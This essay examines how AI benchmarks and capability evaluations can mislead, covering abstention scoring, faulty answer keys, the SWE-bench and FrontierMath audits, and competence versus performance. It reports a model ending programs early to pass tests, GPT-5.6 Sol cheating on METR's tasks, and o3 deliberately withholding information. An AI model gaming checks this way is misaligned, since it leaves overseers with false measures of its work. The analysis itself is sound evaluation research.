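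Most benchmarks reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for a reply such as "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess never scores lower than abstaining. FrontierMath also gives zero for both wrong and missing answers.

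They propose a different rule, which the evaluator states in the prompt. The evaluator picks a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Suppose that the model's answer has a probability c of being correct, which we can call its confidence. On average, answering earns:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive and so doesn't change the sign, gives:

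c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t = c − t

Answering therefore raises the expected score only if c is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% confident of "Canberra" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. Under the usual rule, its expected score would be 0.6, so it should answer.

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above two-thirds. At 70% confidence, the expected gain from answering is 0.1 points, although the model was instructed to answer only above 75%.

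The rule separates whether an answer is correct from whether the model should have given it, which ordinary scoring does not. A model that answers "Canberra" with a confidence of 0.6 is right about Australia's capital but has broken the rule, because its confidence is below 0.75. If it answers "Sydney" with a confidence of 0.8, it has followed the rule but is wrong about the capital. We can use the answer key only to check the capital. To judge whether the model followed the rule, we also need to know its confidence. Inferring from the fact that it answered that its confidence was above 0.75 would introduce another circularity, since no answer could then break the rule.

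Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a way to detect violations of the scoring rule without measuring confidence. A model that follows the rule can't decline a question when the threshold t is 0.5 and answer it when t is 0.9, provided its confidence in the answer doesn't depend on the rule. Moon put 1,000 short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models, taken from successive stages of training. One version made combinations of decisions that no fixed confidence could justify on as many as 40% of the questions tested at several thresholds.

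Moon also added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate slightly, by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold, so the 91% rate alone doesn't show that they had become properly cautious.

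In another test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct. If the probability is 80%, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. The models scored 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), so unreliable confidence estimates can't fully explain why they failed to follow it. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that in a later study by Kalai and his co-authors, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

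Someone also has to choose the threshold t. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which varies by user and task, but they think an arbitrary threshold is acceptable if the prompt states it. That seems right for comparing models, though a score at t = 0.75 would be of little use to a pharmacist who needs 0.999.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

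Benchmark developers want questions that current models can't answer, and the easiest way to find them is to test candidate questions on those models. TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The researchers tested questions on GPT-3 and discarded most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380 without testing them. The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by never answering. The researchers scored separately how informative the replies were. The benchmark measures whether answers are true, so a model that sincerely repeated a misconception would fail it.

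Humanity's Last Exam (2025), a benchmark of expert questions across many subjects, used a stricter filter. Contributors submitted questions with answers, and the system tried each question on several leading models. If the models got it right, the system rejected it before any human reviewer saw it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the benchmark because leading models were already scoring over 90% on popular tests.

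But a model can be marked wrong because its answer is wrong or because the key is, and the filter keeps both kinds of question. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. The models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly, so the filter keeps 190 of those. On the 50 with wrong keys, the models match the key only twice, by luck or by making the same mistake as the question's author, so the filter keeps 48. The share of wrong keys has risen from 5% to about 20% (48 out of 238), and a model that knew every answer would score about 80%. Better filtering models would raise the share of wrong keys further.

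Reviewers can remove bad answer keys if they have time to work out the answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, pointed out in 2025 that the exam's reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse compared the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with the scientific literature and estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. One answer key gives oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. People have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each lasting a tiny fraction of a second, and chemists predict that in bulk it would be solid and fairly reactive. The exam's organisers later reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar group of subjects.

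It is hard to say how much of this the filter caused without knowing the error rate among the questions it rejected. FutureHouse used its own AI system to search the literature before human experts checked a sample, so both the exam and the audit involved a model. But the experts could read the papers the system cited, which makes its verdicts easier to check than an unsupported opinion about oganesson.

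The filter also affects comparisons between models. The models used for filtering get very low scores because the organisers removed the questions those models could answer. A later model's higher score is partly due to real progress and partly due to its not having been used for filtering.

Models can help identify subjects that a benchmark has neglected. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, broke down a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, each with a label such as "English Premier League football discussions". They then checked which features the questions in ten benchmarks activated, and found 314 that the benchmarks missed entirely, including some related to law. The method is useful, but as they acknowledge, it can only find gaps in concepts that those features represent. A subject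 that the model had not learned might not show up as a gap.

### Auditing the failures

SWE-bench had already gone through one major correction when OpenAI audited it in February 2026. In 2024, software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers reviewing each, and kept 500 they considered fair as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

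OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of at least 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and checked for details that a correct solution didn't need. One such problem involves changing how a tool draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution fails if its author chose another name. In 26 others, the tests were too wide. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that repaired three. The remaining seven had assorted faults.

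The 82 problems make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified's 500. That is a minimum, because the engineers did not audit 362 of the problems. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, barely above the best model's score at the time.

Some models passed tests of this kind anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called edit_only, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this setting appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, so its training data evidently contained material about the change. OpenAI found that other companies' models could also reproduce some of the original fixes. A model may therefore pass a faulty problem because it has memorized the answer, or fail one even though it solved the problem as described.

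Because the audit started from failures, it could find correct solutions that the tests rejected, but it was poorly suited to finding wrong solutions that they accepted. Suppose that a model passes 360 of 500 problems, but 20 of those passes are faulty code that the tests failed to catch. Of the 140 solutions that fail, 60 are in fact correct. The model's true score is 360 − 20 + 60 = 400. Auditing only the failures would add the 60 without subtracting the 20, giving 420, which is too high. This kind of error occurs in practice. The OpenAI model that learned to end the program before the tests had finished had its wrong solutions counted as passes, so an audit of failures would have missed them.

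OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and found that about 30% of its 731 public problems were broken.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that new scores would have to wait for a thorough human review. In the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 147, or 42%. The final figure may be higher than the first because people found errors that the AI-assisted review had missed, or because it includes less serious errors.

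Experts had written and vetted these problems, so the result should worry anyone who relies on an unaudited expert key. Models also helped correct the standard by which evaluators measure them. This need not be circular, because if a model's output shows that an author forgot a case, a mathematician can check the case independently. The reasoning would be circular if reviewers changed an answer because several leading models agreed on another one, and someone then cited those models' scores on the corrected problems as evidence of their ability. Errors that the models share with the authors are also likely to remain, since no disagreement would draw attention to them.

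### How thermometers got better

People have to correct benchmarks without a reliable standard, and scientists once had the same problem with thermometers, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To test that, scientists had to measure mercury's volume at known temperatures, but to know the temperatures they needed a thermometer they already trusted.

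According to Chang, people first accepted early instruments because the liquid in them generally rose when things felt hotter, and then used the instruments to correct those sensations. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water will feel cooler to the first hand than to the second. The instrument gives a single reading, which fits better with everything else we know about the water, so we trust it over our hands. To put numbers on the scale, scientists needed fixed points. The temperature of boiling water varied with the air pressure and even with the vessel, but they found that the steam above it was steadier.

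The choice between mercury and other substances was harder. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault decided to assume as little as possible. He reasoned that a thing can have only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of a good type should agree with one another. He found that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he varied the density of the air inside, so he preferred them. This ruled out the mercury thermometer as a precise standard without assuming an answer to the original question, though it did not prove that air expands evenly.

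Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. On his account, the process can make progress without a secure foundation, as long as later stages are more precise, more consistent or more widely applicable than earlier ones.

Correcting a benchmark resembles this in one important respect. An expert's answer, like the sensation of warmth, is a starting point that people are right to use and to revise. Good corrections also rest on reasons independent of any model's score. We can see that get_annotation is missing from the problem description, or that 17 divides 85, without knowing which models passed.

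The resemblance to Regnault's test weakens when models do the checking. His test worked because he deliberately varied the glass. If he had compared only thermometers made from the same glass, they would have agreed and shared the same error. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their agreement on an answer is weaker evidence than it appears. A proof in Lean, a laboratory measurement or a mathematician working alone is a more independent check.

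Auditing only the failures is like re-examining a thermometer only on days when the reading seems too low. Each correction might be justified, but the corrected record would be too warm. Similarly, a model's score would be too high, because wrong answers marked as passes would go uncorrected. An evaluator can avoid this by also auditing a random sample of the passes.

A model may also have read the benchmark, whereas the mercury in a thermometer can't learn where the boiling point is supposed to be. Better auditing can't remove this difference. It is one reason Epoch AI keeps nearly all of its FrontierMath problems private, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of them. SWE-bench draws on public code, and correcting its tests wouldn't remove what GPT-5.2 learned from the release notes.

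Mathematics is therefore the best case for iteration, because people can usually show that a key is wrong without relying on the models under test. The record for programming is less encouraging. Experts cleaned up SWE-bench once, but at least 16.4% of the cleaned-up version was still faulty. Its recommended replacement may be worse, so it isn't clear that the later stages have improved on the earlier ones. People could endlessly revise the label for whether a remark about someone's art is supportive unless they first decided whose reactions it was meant to record.

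## Telling inability from poor performance

An evaluator with an accurate answer key can establish that a model's answer is wrong, but not that the model was unable to give the right one. The model may have reached its output limit, or done a different task from the one it was given. Psychologists have the same problem with young children and animals, and often deal with it by changing the test conditions to see whether the failure goes away.

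The usual terms for this come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the use of that ability on a given occasion. Most people struggle with the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but it is grammatical. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains why linguists do not conclude that English grammar forbids so much nesting. The difficulty grows with each level and varies with details such as whether the innermost noun is a pronoun, whereas "John ate apple the" just sounds wrong. Limited working memory explains these differences in difficulty better than a rule of grammar would.

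We can observe only performance, so we have to infer competence from what a person or model does in favourable conditions. If we define favourable conditions as those in which the answers are right, we have the same problem as with Ann, whose ideal conditions for adding were defined as those in which she gave the correct sum.

### Running out of room

A limit on the length of replies is one of the easiest conditions to check. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave 150 mathematics questions to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, and stopped each reply at 2,048 tokens. Of the 450 replies from the Qwen models, 49 reached the limit before giving a final answer. An ordinary accuracy score would count these as wrong. On 150 multiple-choice questions with the same limit, none of the models' replies were cut off before a final answer.

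The DeepSeek models reached the token limit in only 5 of their 300 mathematics replies. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, the models finished all five, and an automatic scorer marked three correct and two wrong. So reaching the limit on a question doesn't show that a model could have answered it with more tokens. Yang and Hou did not raise the limit for the Qwen models on the mathematics questions, so we don't know how many of the 49 they could have answered.

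This case avoids evidential circularity, because Yang and Hou recorded how each reply ended before anyone judged whether it was correct.

### Giving models the same help as people

Some early evidence about conditions came from nested sentences like the one about the mouse. Researchers had reported that language models handled such sentences less reliably than people. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen pointed out, in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, that the people had received instructions and training, while the models had received only the test sentences. When he gave large models a simple prompt, with much less content than the people's training, they did consistently better than the people and still did well on sentences nested more deeply than those the people were tested on. His reanalysis of the earlier data also suggested that people may have been guessing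 at first on the hardest sentences.

Lampinen's result shows that the earlier comparison had changed both the kind of participant and the amount of help, but it doesn't establish that models process these sentences as people do.

Developmental psychologists call the incidental difficulties of a test "task demands". For example, a child may know where a toy is but not understand the question about it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability in language models. They tested analogies, reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer, word prediction and judgements of grammar. For grammar, a researcher can ask a model whether "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a good sentence, or check whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".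 Asking is more demanding because the model also has to interpret the question.

Models did worse on the more demanding tests, and the drop was largest for smaller models and those trained on less text. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one.

Both studies used models that are now outdated, but newer work shows a similar gap. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 psychological tests for 54 open models. In one test, participants answer general-knowledge questions with two options and state how confident they are in each answer. The informativeness of their confidence can be scored by how often a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.714. For the 41 models where the researchers could compare both measures, stated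 confidence scored 0.569, while the probabilities the models assigned to the two options scored 0.763.

An evaluator who only asked the models how confident they were would conclude that they could hardly tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The probabilities contain information that distinguishes the two, but Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the models use it to control their behavior.

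In another test, the models sorted strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, sorted 86.7% of the strings correctly and bet one sweet every time. The researchers then repeated the test with the bets labelled A and B, trying both ways of matching letters to amounts. Of the 51 models in this second run, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for, so their bets mostly measured a preference for a letter.

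### Two letters back

The n-back test is a standard measure of working memory. Letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier. In the sequence K, F, K, the third letter is a match in 2-back but not in 1-back. Researchers found that the scores of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell sharply as n rose from 1 to 3. They concluded that the model had a working memory limit of about three items, similar to a person's.

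In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) suspected that some models had misunderstood the test. They ran GPT-3.5 and seven open models on 50 sequences of 24 letters at each level. Every model received instructions and a complete worked example, and had to name the letter it was comparing with the current one so the researchers could see which letter it had retrieved. The table gives the percentage of correct retrievals for four of the models.

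| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 1.5 14B** | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 100 | 57 | 36 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 100 | 99 | 93 |

When given instructions for 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B retrieved the immediately preceding letter almost every time, which means it was doing 1-back well. If a person did this, we would say they had misunderstood the instructions, not that they had a bad memory.

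Gemma 2 27B usually started with 2-back and drifted into 1-back about halfway through the sequence. To test whether its own mistakes caused this, Hu and Lewis replaced some of its early answers with 1-back answers. The more 1-back answers the text contained, the more often the model later gave them. Llama 3.1 70B kept to the right task, and Hu and Lewis tested it up to 10-back. At 10-back, it retrieved the correct letter 57% of the time, or 72% if it first saw worked examples of every level from 1-back to 10-back.

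The letters the model retrieves are more informative here than the usual score, which counts only whether it correctly says "identical" or "different". Since 8 of the 24 letters are matches, a model that always says "different" scores 67%. Llama scored 72% at 10-back without the extra examples, so it would be hard to tell from that score alone whether it was doing the task.

Hu and Lewis also tried a procedure closer to the one psychologists use with people, who practise on short sequences and get feedback. Qwen failed to give two correct answers in a row in ten attempts, and Llama's retrieval on 3-back fell from 93% to 62%. So conditions that suit people don't necessarily suit models, even when the aim is to treat both equally.

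GPT-3.5's low scores are therefore weak evidence that its memory holds only three items. The wrong answers followed the rule for another task, which gave Hu and Lewis a better reason than the low scores to suspect a misunderstanding. Still, following instructions is also an ability, and knowing that Qwen's memory was fine would not help someone who needed a model to do 2-back.

In the n-back test of Hou and colleagues, models reported a match on 33% of ordinary non-matching letters in 2-back, compared with 7% for people. To check whether this was due to models that weren't doing the task at all, the researchers looked only at the 32 models that reported a match significantly more often when there was one than when there wasn't. The excess over people was just as large in this group. But the criterion was easy to meet, and 19 of the 32 had an accuracy below 60% when matches and non-matches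 counted equally, where guessing would give 50%. Only three reached 80%, all of which write out their reasoning before answering.

A model can also pass a check of this kind without doing the task. In the text version of the Stroop test, a model is given a word with a colour label, such as "red" with the label "blue", and must name the label and ignore the word. The check used only items on which the word and the label agree, so a model that always read out the word would pass it.

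### Can't or won't

A model may also have an ability and not use it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simple game. Each copy had tasks that needed pieces of information held by the others. It could ask for a piece, send one when asked, and submit a task when it had everything. Sending a piece neither cost nor earned the sender anything, and the instructions were to maximize the group's total revenue. A program that always asked, sent and submitted immediately completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% as many.

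The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out where the models failed. When a program answered every request, o3 only had to ask and submit, and it reached 95% of the ideal total. When a program made all the requests, o3 only had to send, and it reached 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, reaching 26% when it had to ask and 86% when it had to send.

So o3 can ask for what it needs and submit the result. This does not prove that it could also have sent the information, because a model that lost track of incoming requests would get the same score. But a small payment for each piece sent improved the results of the models that had been withholding information, which suggests that they already knew how to send it. Yadav and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and found explicit decisions to withhold information.

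### Does the distinction apply to models?

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against two mistakes. One is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, overlooking incidental obstacles that may have caused the failure. The other is to deny that a model has an ability because it succeeds by a different method from ours. A model might add without carrying, for example, and still be able to add. They recommend combining behavioural experiments with studies of what happens inside the model, and revising each in light of the other.

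Whether an obstacle is incidental depends on what we are testing. Difficulty following the instructions is incidental in a test of memory but not in a test of following instructions. An evaluator who doesn't decide beforehand which obstacles are incidental can explain away any failure, just as one could always say that conditions weren't normal when an animal mistook a cow for a horse, even at noon.

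Ziv and colleagues think that current models show no meaningful distinction between competence and performance like the one in people. When people have trouble with the sentence about the mouse, we can identify the cause. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or memory would change how a model handles such sentences. They also argue that a model provides only probabilities, which are not judgements of correctness. The two can differ, since "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a likely mistake and the sentence about the mouse is correct but unlikely. They find a model's answers to direct questions about grammar hard to interpret, so they wouldn't accept these as a substitute.

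Lampinen's experiment shows that a model's handling of nested sentences depends on the prompt. Ziv and colleagues could reply that a new prompt is a new input, not extra time or memory. Models that reason in writing are a harder case for them, because these models use more steps on some questions than on others. The three best models on Hou and colleagues' n-back test all reason in writing, but they differ from the rest in other ways too, and n-back doesn't test grammar.

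The disagreement matters less to an evaluator than to a linguist. Ziv and colleagues have a good objection to the claim that a model contains a grammar which its behaviour reflects imperfectly. An evaluator who says that a model could have answered correctly with a different prompt is making a weaker claim, and can test it by changing the prompt.

### "Whatever I ask, output 57"

Someone who changes the prompt until the model succeeds needs to know when a success is evidence of ability. Harding and Sharadin give the fullest analysis of this question in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They begin with the example of Kevin, who can distinguish Ming vases from forgeries. If he gets one wrong because the light is bad, he still has the ability. But he could also get every vase right without being able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He might have memorized these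 particular vases and their labels, or he might be picking out the damaged vases, which happen to be the forgeries.

For a language model, Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt, the sampling settings and even the way that text is divided into tokens as background conditions. They suggest that researchers generally rely on the following definition, which we can call the "some conditions exist" definition:

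- A model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at the task across a range of questions.

This definition allows for Kevin's bad light, because failing in one set of conditions doesn't exclude succeeding in another. It requires reliability because a program that picked tokens at random would occasionally produce any given answer. But it doesn't exclude success by coincidence. Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model outputs 57, which is correct but isn't evidence that it can add.

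The success can be made reliable even though this prompt works for only one sum, because Harding and Sharadin count any rule for turning questions into prompts as a background condition. The rule could be to write the correct sum into each prompt, so that the prompt for 12 + 15 begins "Whatever I ask, output 27." With that rule, a model that can only copy numbers succeeds every time, so by the definition it can add.

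Language models also succeed by coincidence in practice. BERT, an early language model, did well on benchmarks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that it relied largely on shortcuts, such as answering "yes" when the two sentences shared enough words. It did much worse on examples written so that this shortcut fails. For instance, "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. Researchers also found that GPT-4 had memorized most of a dataset they were using to test causal reasoning.

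Harding and Sharadin solve this by adding a condition. An old idea in philosophy is that you can do something if you would succeed if you tried. On their version, a model can do a task if there are background conditions in which the following holds reliably across questions:

- If the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, then the model succeeds at the task.

They call such an output a case of "trying", but they don't mean that the model has intentions. Whether an output is directed at a task depends on how well that explanation predicts what the model would do if the input were different. They propose a test with two parts, and the output must pass both:

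1. It changes when we change the input in ways that are relevant to the task.
2. It stays the same when we change the input in ways that are irrelevant to the task.

Suppose the prompt is just "What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57. If the model is adding, its output should change when we replace 23 with 24 and stay the same when we replace "+" with "plus". If the prompt also says "Whatever I ask, output 57", the output stays at 57 when we replace 23 with 24, so it fails the first test. Harding and Sharadin also consider a prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60. If the model happens to output 57, rewording the question will probably produce a different number, so this output fails the second test.

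The evaluation then has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Run the questions in each set.
4. Using a test chosen in advance, discard every output that is not directed at the task.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, in at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions.

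The analysis usefully separates a change's effect on whether a model attempts a task from its effect on how well the model does when it tries. Harding and Sharadin suggest that training on human ratings makes a model much less likely to try to write hate speech, but leaves it about as good at writing it when it does try. Showing a model a few examples may help it attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting. Harding and Sharadin also recommend comparing models in the conditions that suit each one best, even if that means using different prompts.

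Models that never try raise a difficulty for the definition. If training left a model that no prompt could get to attempt hate speech, we would probably say it had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. If the "if" in the definition is read as an ordinary one, any conditions in which the model never tries satisfy the definition, since no attempt fails. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model. They also warn that the result is less reliable when few outputs remain after step 4.

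### Which changes are relevant?

Applying the test requires some knowledge of the correct answers, even though it measures only whether outputs change. Suppose we change 23 + 34 to 24 + 33. Both numbers are different, but a model that adds perfectly will still output 57. If this counts as a relevant change, the model fails the first part of the test. We therefore have to choose changes that alter the correct answer.

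We only need to know whether two questions have the same answer, which is often easier than knowing the answers in the key. Someone could know that Australia and Canada have different capitals without knowing either capital. The second part of the test requires us to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing. That would be a problem for a theory of meaning, but an evaluator can safely assume that "plus" means the same as "+".

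The test can also keep incorrect outputs. Suppose a model's answer to every sum is too high by one, so that it outputs 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34. Its outputs change with the numbers and not with the wording, so we keep them as attempts at addition and mark them wrong. The analysis avoids circularity because it doesn't define an attempt by whether the answer is correct, which leaves open that a model could get every sum wrong even in the best conditions available.

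But the same outputs would also count as *successful* attempts at a different task, adding two numbers and then adding one. This is Kripke's problem with Ann again. Both explanations predict the same outputs for every sum, so no perturbation can separate them. We prefer to say that the model is trying to add because we asked it to add. This is a reasonable basis for an evaluation and is independent of the model's score, but it depends on our intentions.

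In practice, step 4 may discard real mistakes. A model that is bad at long sums might give one wrong answer when the question has a plus sign and another when it has the word "plus". We would discard the answer because it changed with an irrelevant detail of the wording. Suppose that out of 100 sums, a model gets 70 right and 10 wrong in the same way whatever the wording, and gets 20 wrong in ways that vary with the wording. Discarding the 20 raises its score from 70% to 87.5% (70 out of 80). If all 30 of its mistakes had varied, its score would have been 100%. The definition of ability allows for errors, but applying it this way can hide most of them. Evaluators should therefore report how many outputs they discarded and how many of those were wrong.

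Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves almost nothing to use in the second part. It may also be unclear how much we need to reword a question before a memorized answer no longer fits. And a test of behaviour cannot distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs, so they think researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

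In the n-back experiment, Qwen's answers in the 2-back test were really answers to the 1-back task, so under step 4 we would discard nearly all of them. We then couldn't conclude anything about its memory for letters two steps back, which seems right.

### Three prompts

Suppose a tester has 200 questions about capital cities and three prompts. She tries each prompt on the first 100 questions, and the model scores 62, 78 and 91. She wants to report what the model can do in good conditions, so she chooses the third prompt. If she also publishes the 91, she is using the same score both to judge that the conditions are good and to measure the model in them.

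The 91 is likely to be too high, because the highest of several scores tends to be one that benefited from luck. But if each prompt gave the model a 77% chance of answering each question correctly, which is the average of the three scores, its score on 100 questions would typically vary by only about four points (√(100 × 0.77 × 0.23) ≈ 4.2). Both 62 and 91 are more than three times that far from 77, so the third prompt is probably better than the first. Luck matters more as the number of prompts increases. If she tried 100 prompts that each gave the model a 77% chance, and their scores varied independently, the best would score about 88 on average. Scores on the same questions are not fully independent, so the effect would be smaller in practice.

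She can avoid this by running the third prompt on the other 100 questions and publishing that score. She has then used the first 100 questions to choose the prompt and the second 100 to measure the model, which removes the evidential circularity from her choice of prompt. This works only if she doesn't use the new score to choose another prompt. If she scores 84, is disappointed, and tries a fourth prompt, the second set has become part of the selection.

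Testing with new questions also detects the simplest version of the trick with 57. The prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57" is perfect if the only question is 23 + 34, but nearly useless on other sums. New questions don't detect the trick of writing the correct sum into each prompt, because a tester who does this will look up the new answers too. The tester therefore has to choose her prompts without consulting the answer key to the second set. BERT's shortcut would also work on the second set if that set had the same pattern as the first, so the perturbation test is still useful.

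The score of 84 estimates how the model does with the best of three prompts. A fourth prompt might have been better, so 84 isn't an upper limit on the model's ability. It also doesn't estimate performance in everyday use, where results will be closer to 62 if most people write prompts like the first. If the tester compares this model with another for which she tried 100 prompts, the comparison will favor the other model, because she searched harder for a prompt that suits it. Testing both models on new questions won't remove that advantage.

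### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026, the measurement of a leading model changed by a factor of more than twenty depending on which outputs were counted. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its written reasoning before release, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the report.

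METR summarizes a model's results as a 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

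GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic software for running agents. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. The trade publication R&D World reports what happened to the estimate under three different policies:

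| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR said it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of what the model could do. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. The middle one has a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, and the upper bound is more than five years of full-time work.

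In their fourth step, Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding cases of cheating, at least if cheating shows that the model was not directed at the task. Their test could help establish this. If a model is directed at fixing a program, its output shouldn't depend on how the evaluator checks the result. If the output changes when the evaluator changes only the checking software, the model was probably directed at passing the check.

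But 71 hours isn't necessarily a sensible compromise, even though it lies between the other two figures. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 honestly, fails 10 honestly and cheats on 40. Its success rate is 50% if we count cheating as failure, 90% if we count it as success, and 83% (50 out of 60) if we discard those attempts. If the model cheats only on tasks it can't do, 50% is the right estimate of its ability. If it could have solved all 40 honestly, the right estimate is 90%. The 83% estimate is right only if the model would have done as well on those 40 tasks without cheating as it did on the other 60.

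There is little reason to expect that. A model may well cheat more on tasks that are hard for it, and discarding the attempts in which it cheated would then make it look better than it is. METR also lost data from several long tasks, which left it with few attempts at some of the most informative ones. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in this situation.

The three policies also serve different purposes. A company that wants working software from an unsupervised model should count cheating as failure, because it won't get what it asked for. Someone worried about what the model could achieve if it stopped cheating needs to know how it would have done on those tasks, which none of the three figures shows. The direct way to find out is to close the loopholes and run the same tasks again, although the model might find other loopholes or behave differently because it is being tested.

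## Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

A model may do better or worse in a test than in ordinary use, and an evaluator then has to decide which conditions to count as normal. Ordinary use is the obvious choice for finding out what people will get from the model, but it may be a poor guide to what the model can do, because users may never bring out some of its abilities. A test may miss some too, and an evaluator who doesn't already know what the model can do can't tell what was missed. Some researchers have therefore built models whose abilities they know in advance.

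### Models with a password

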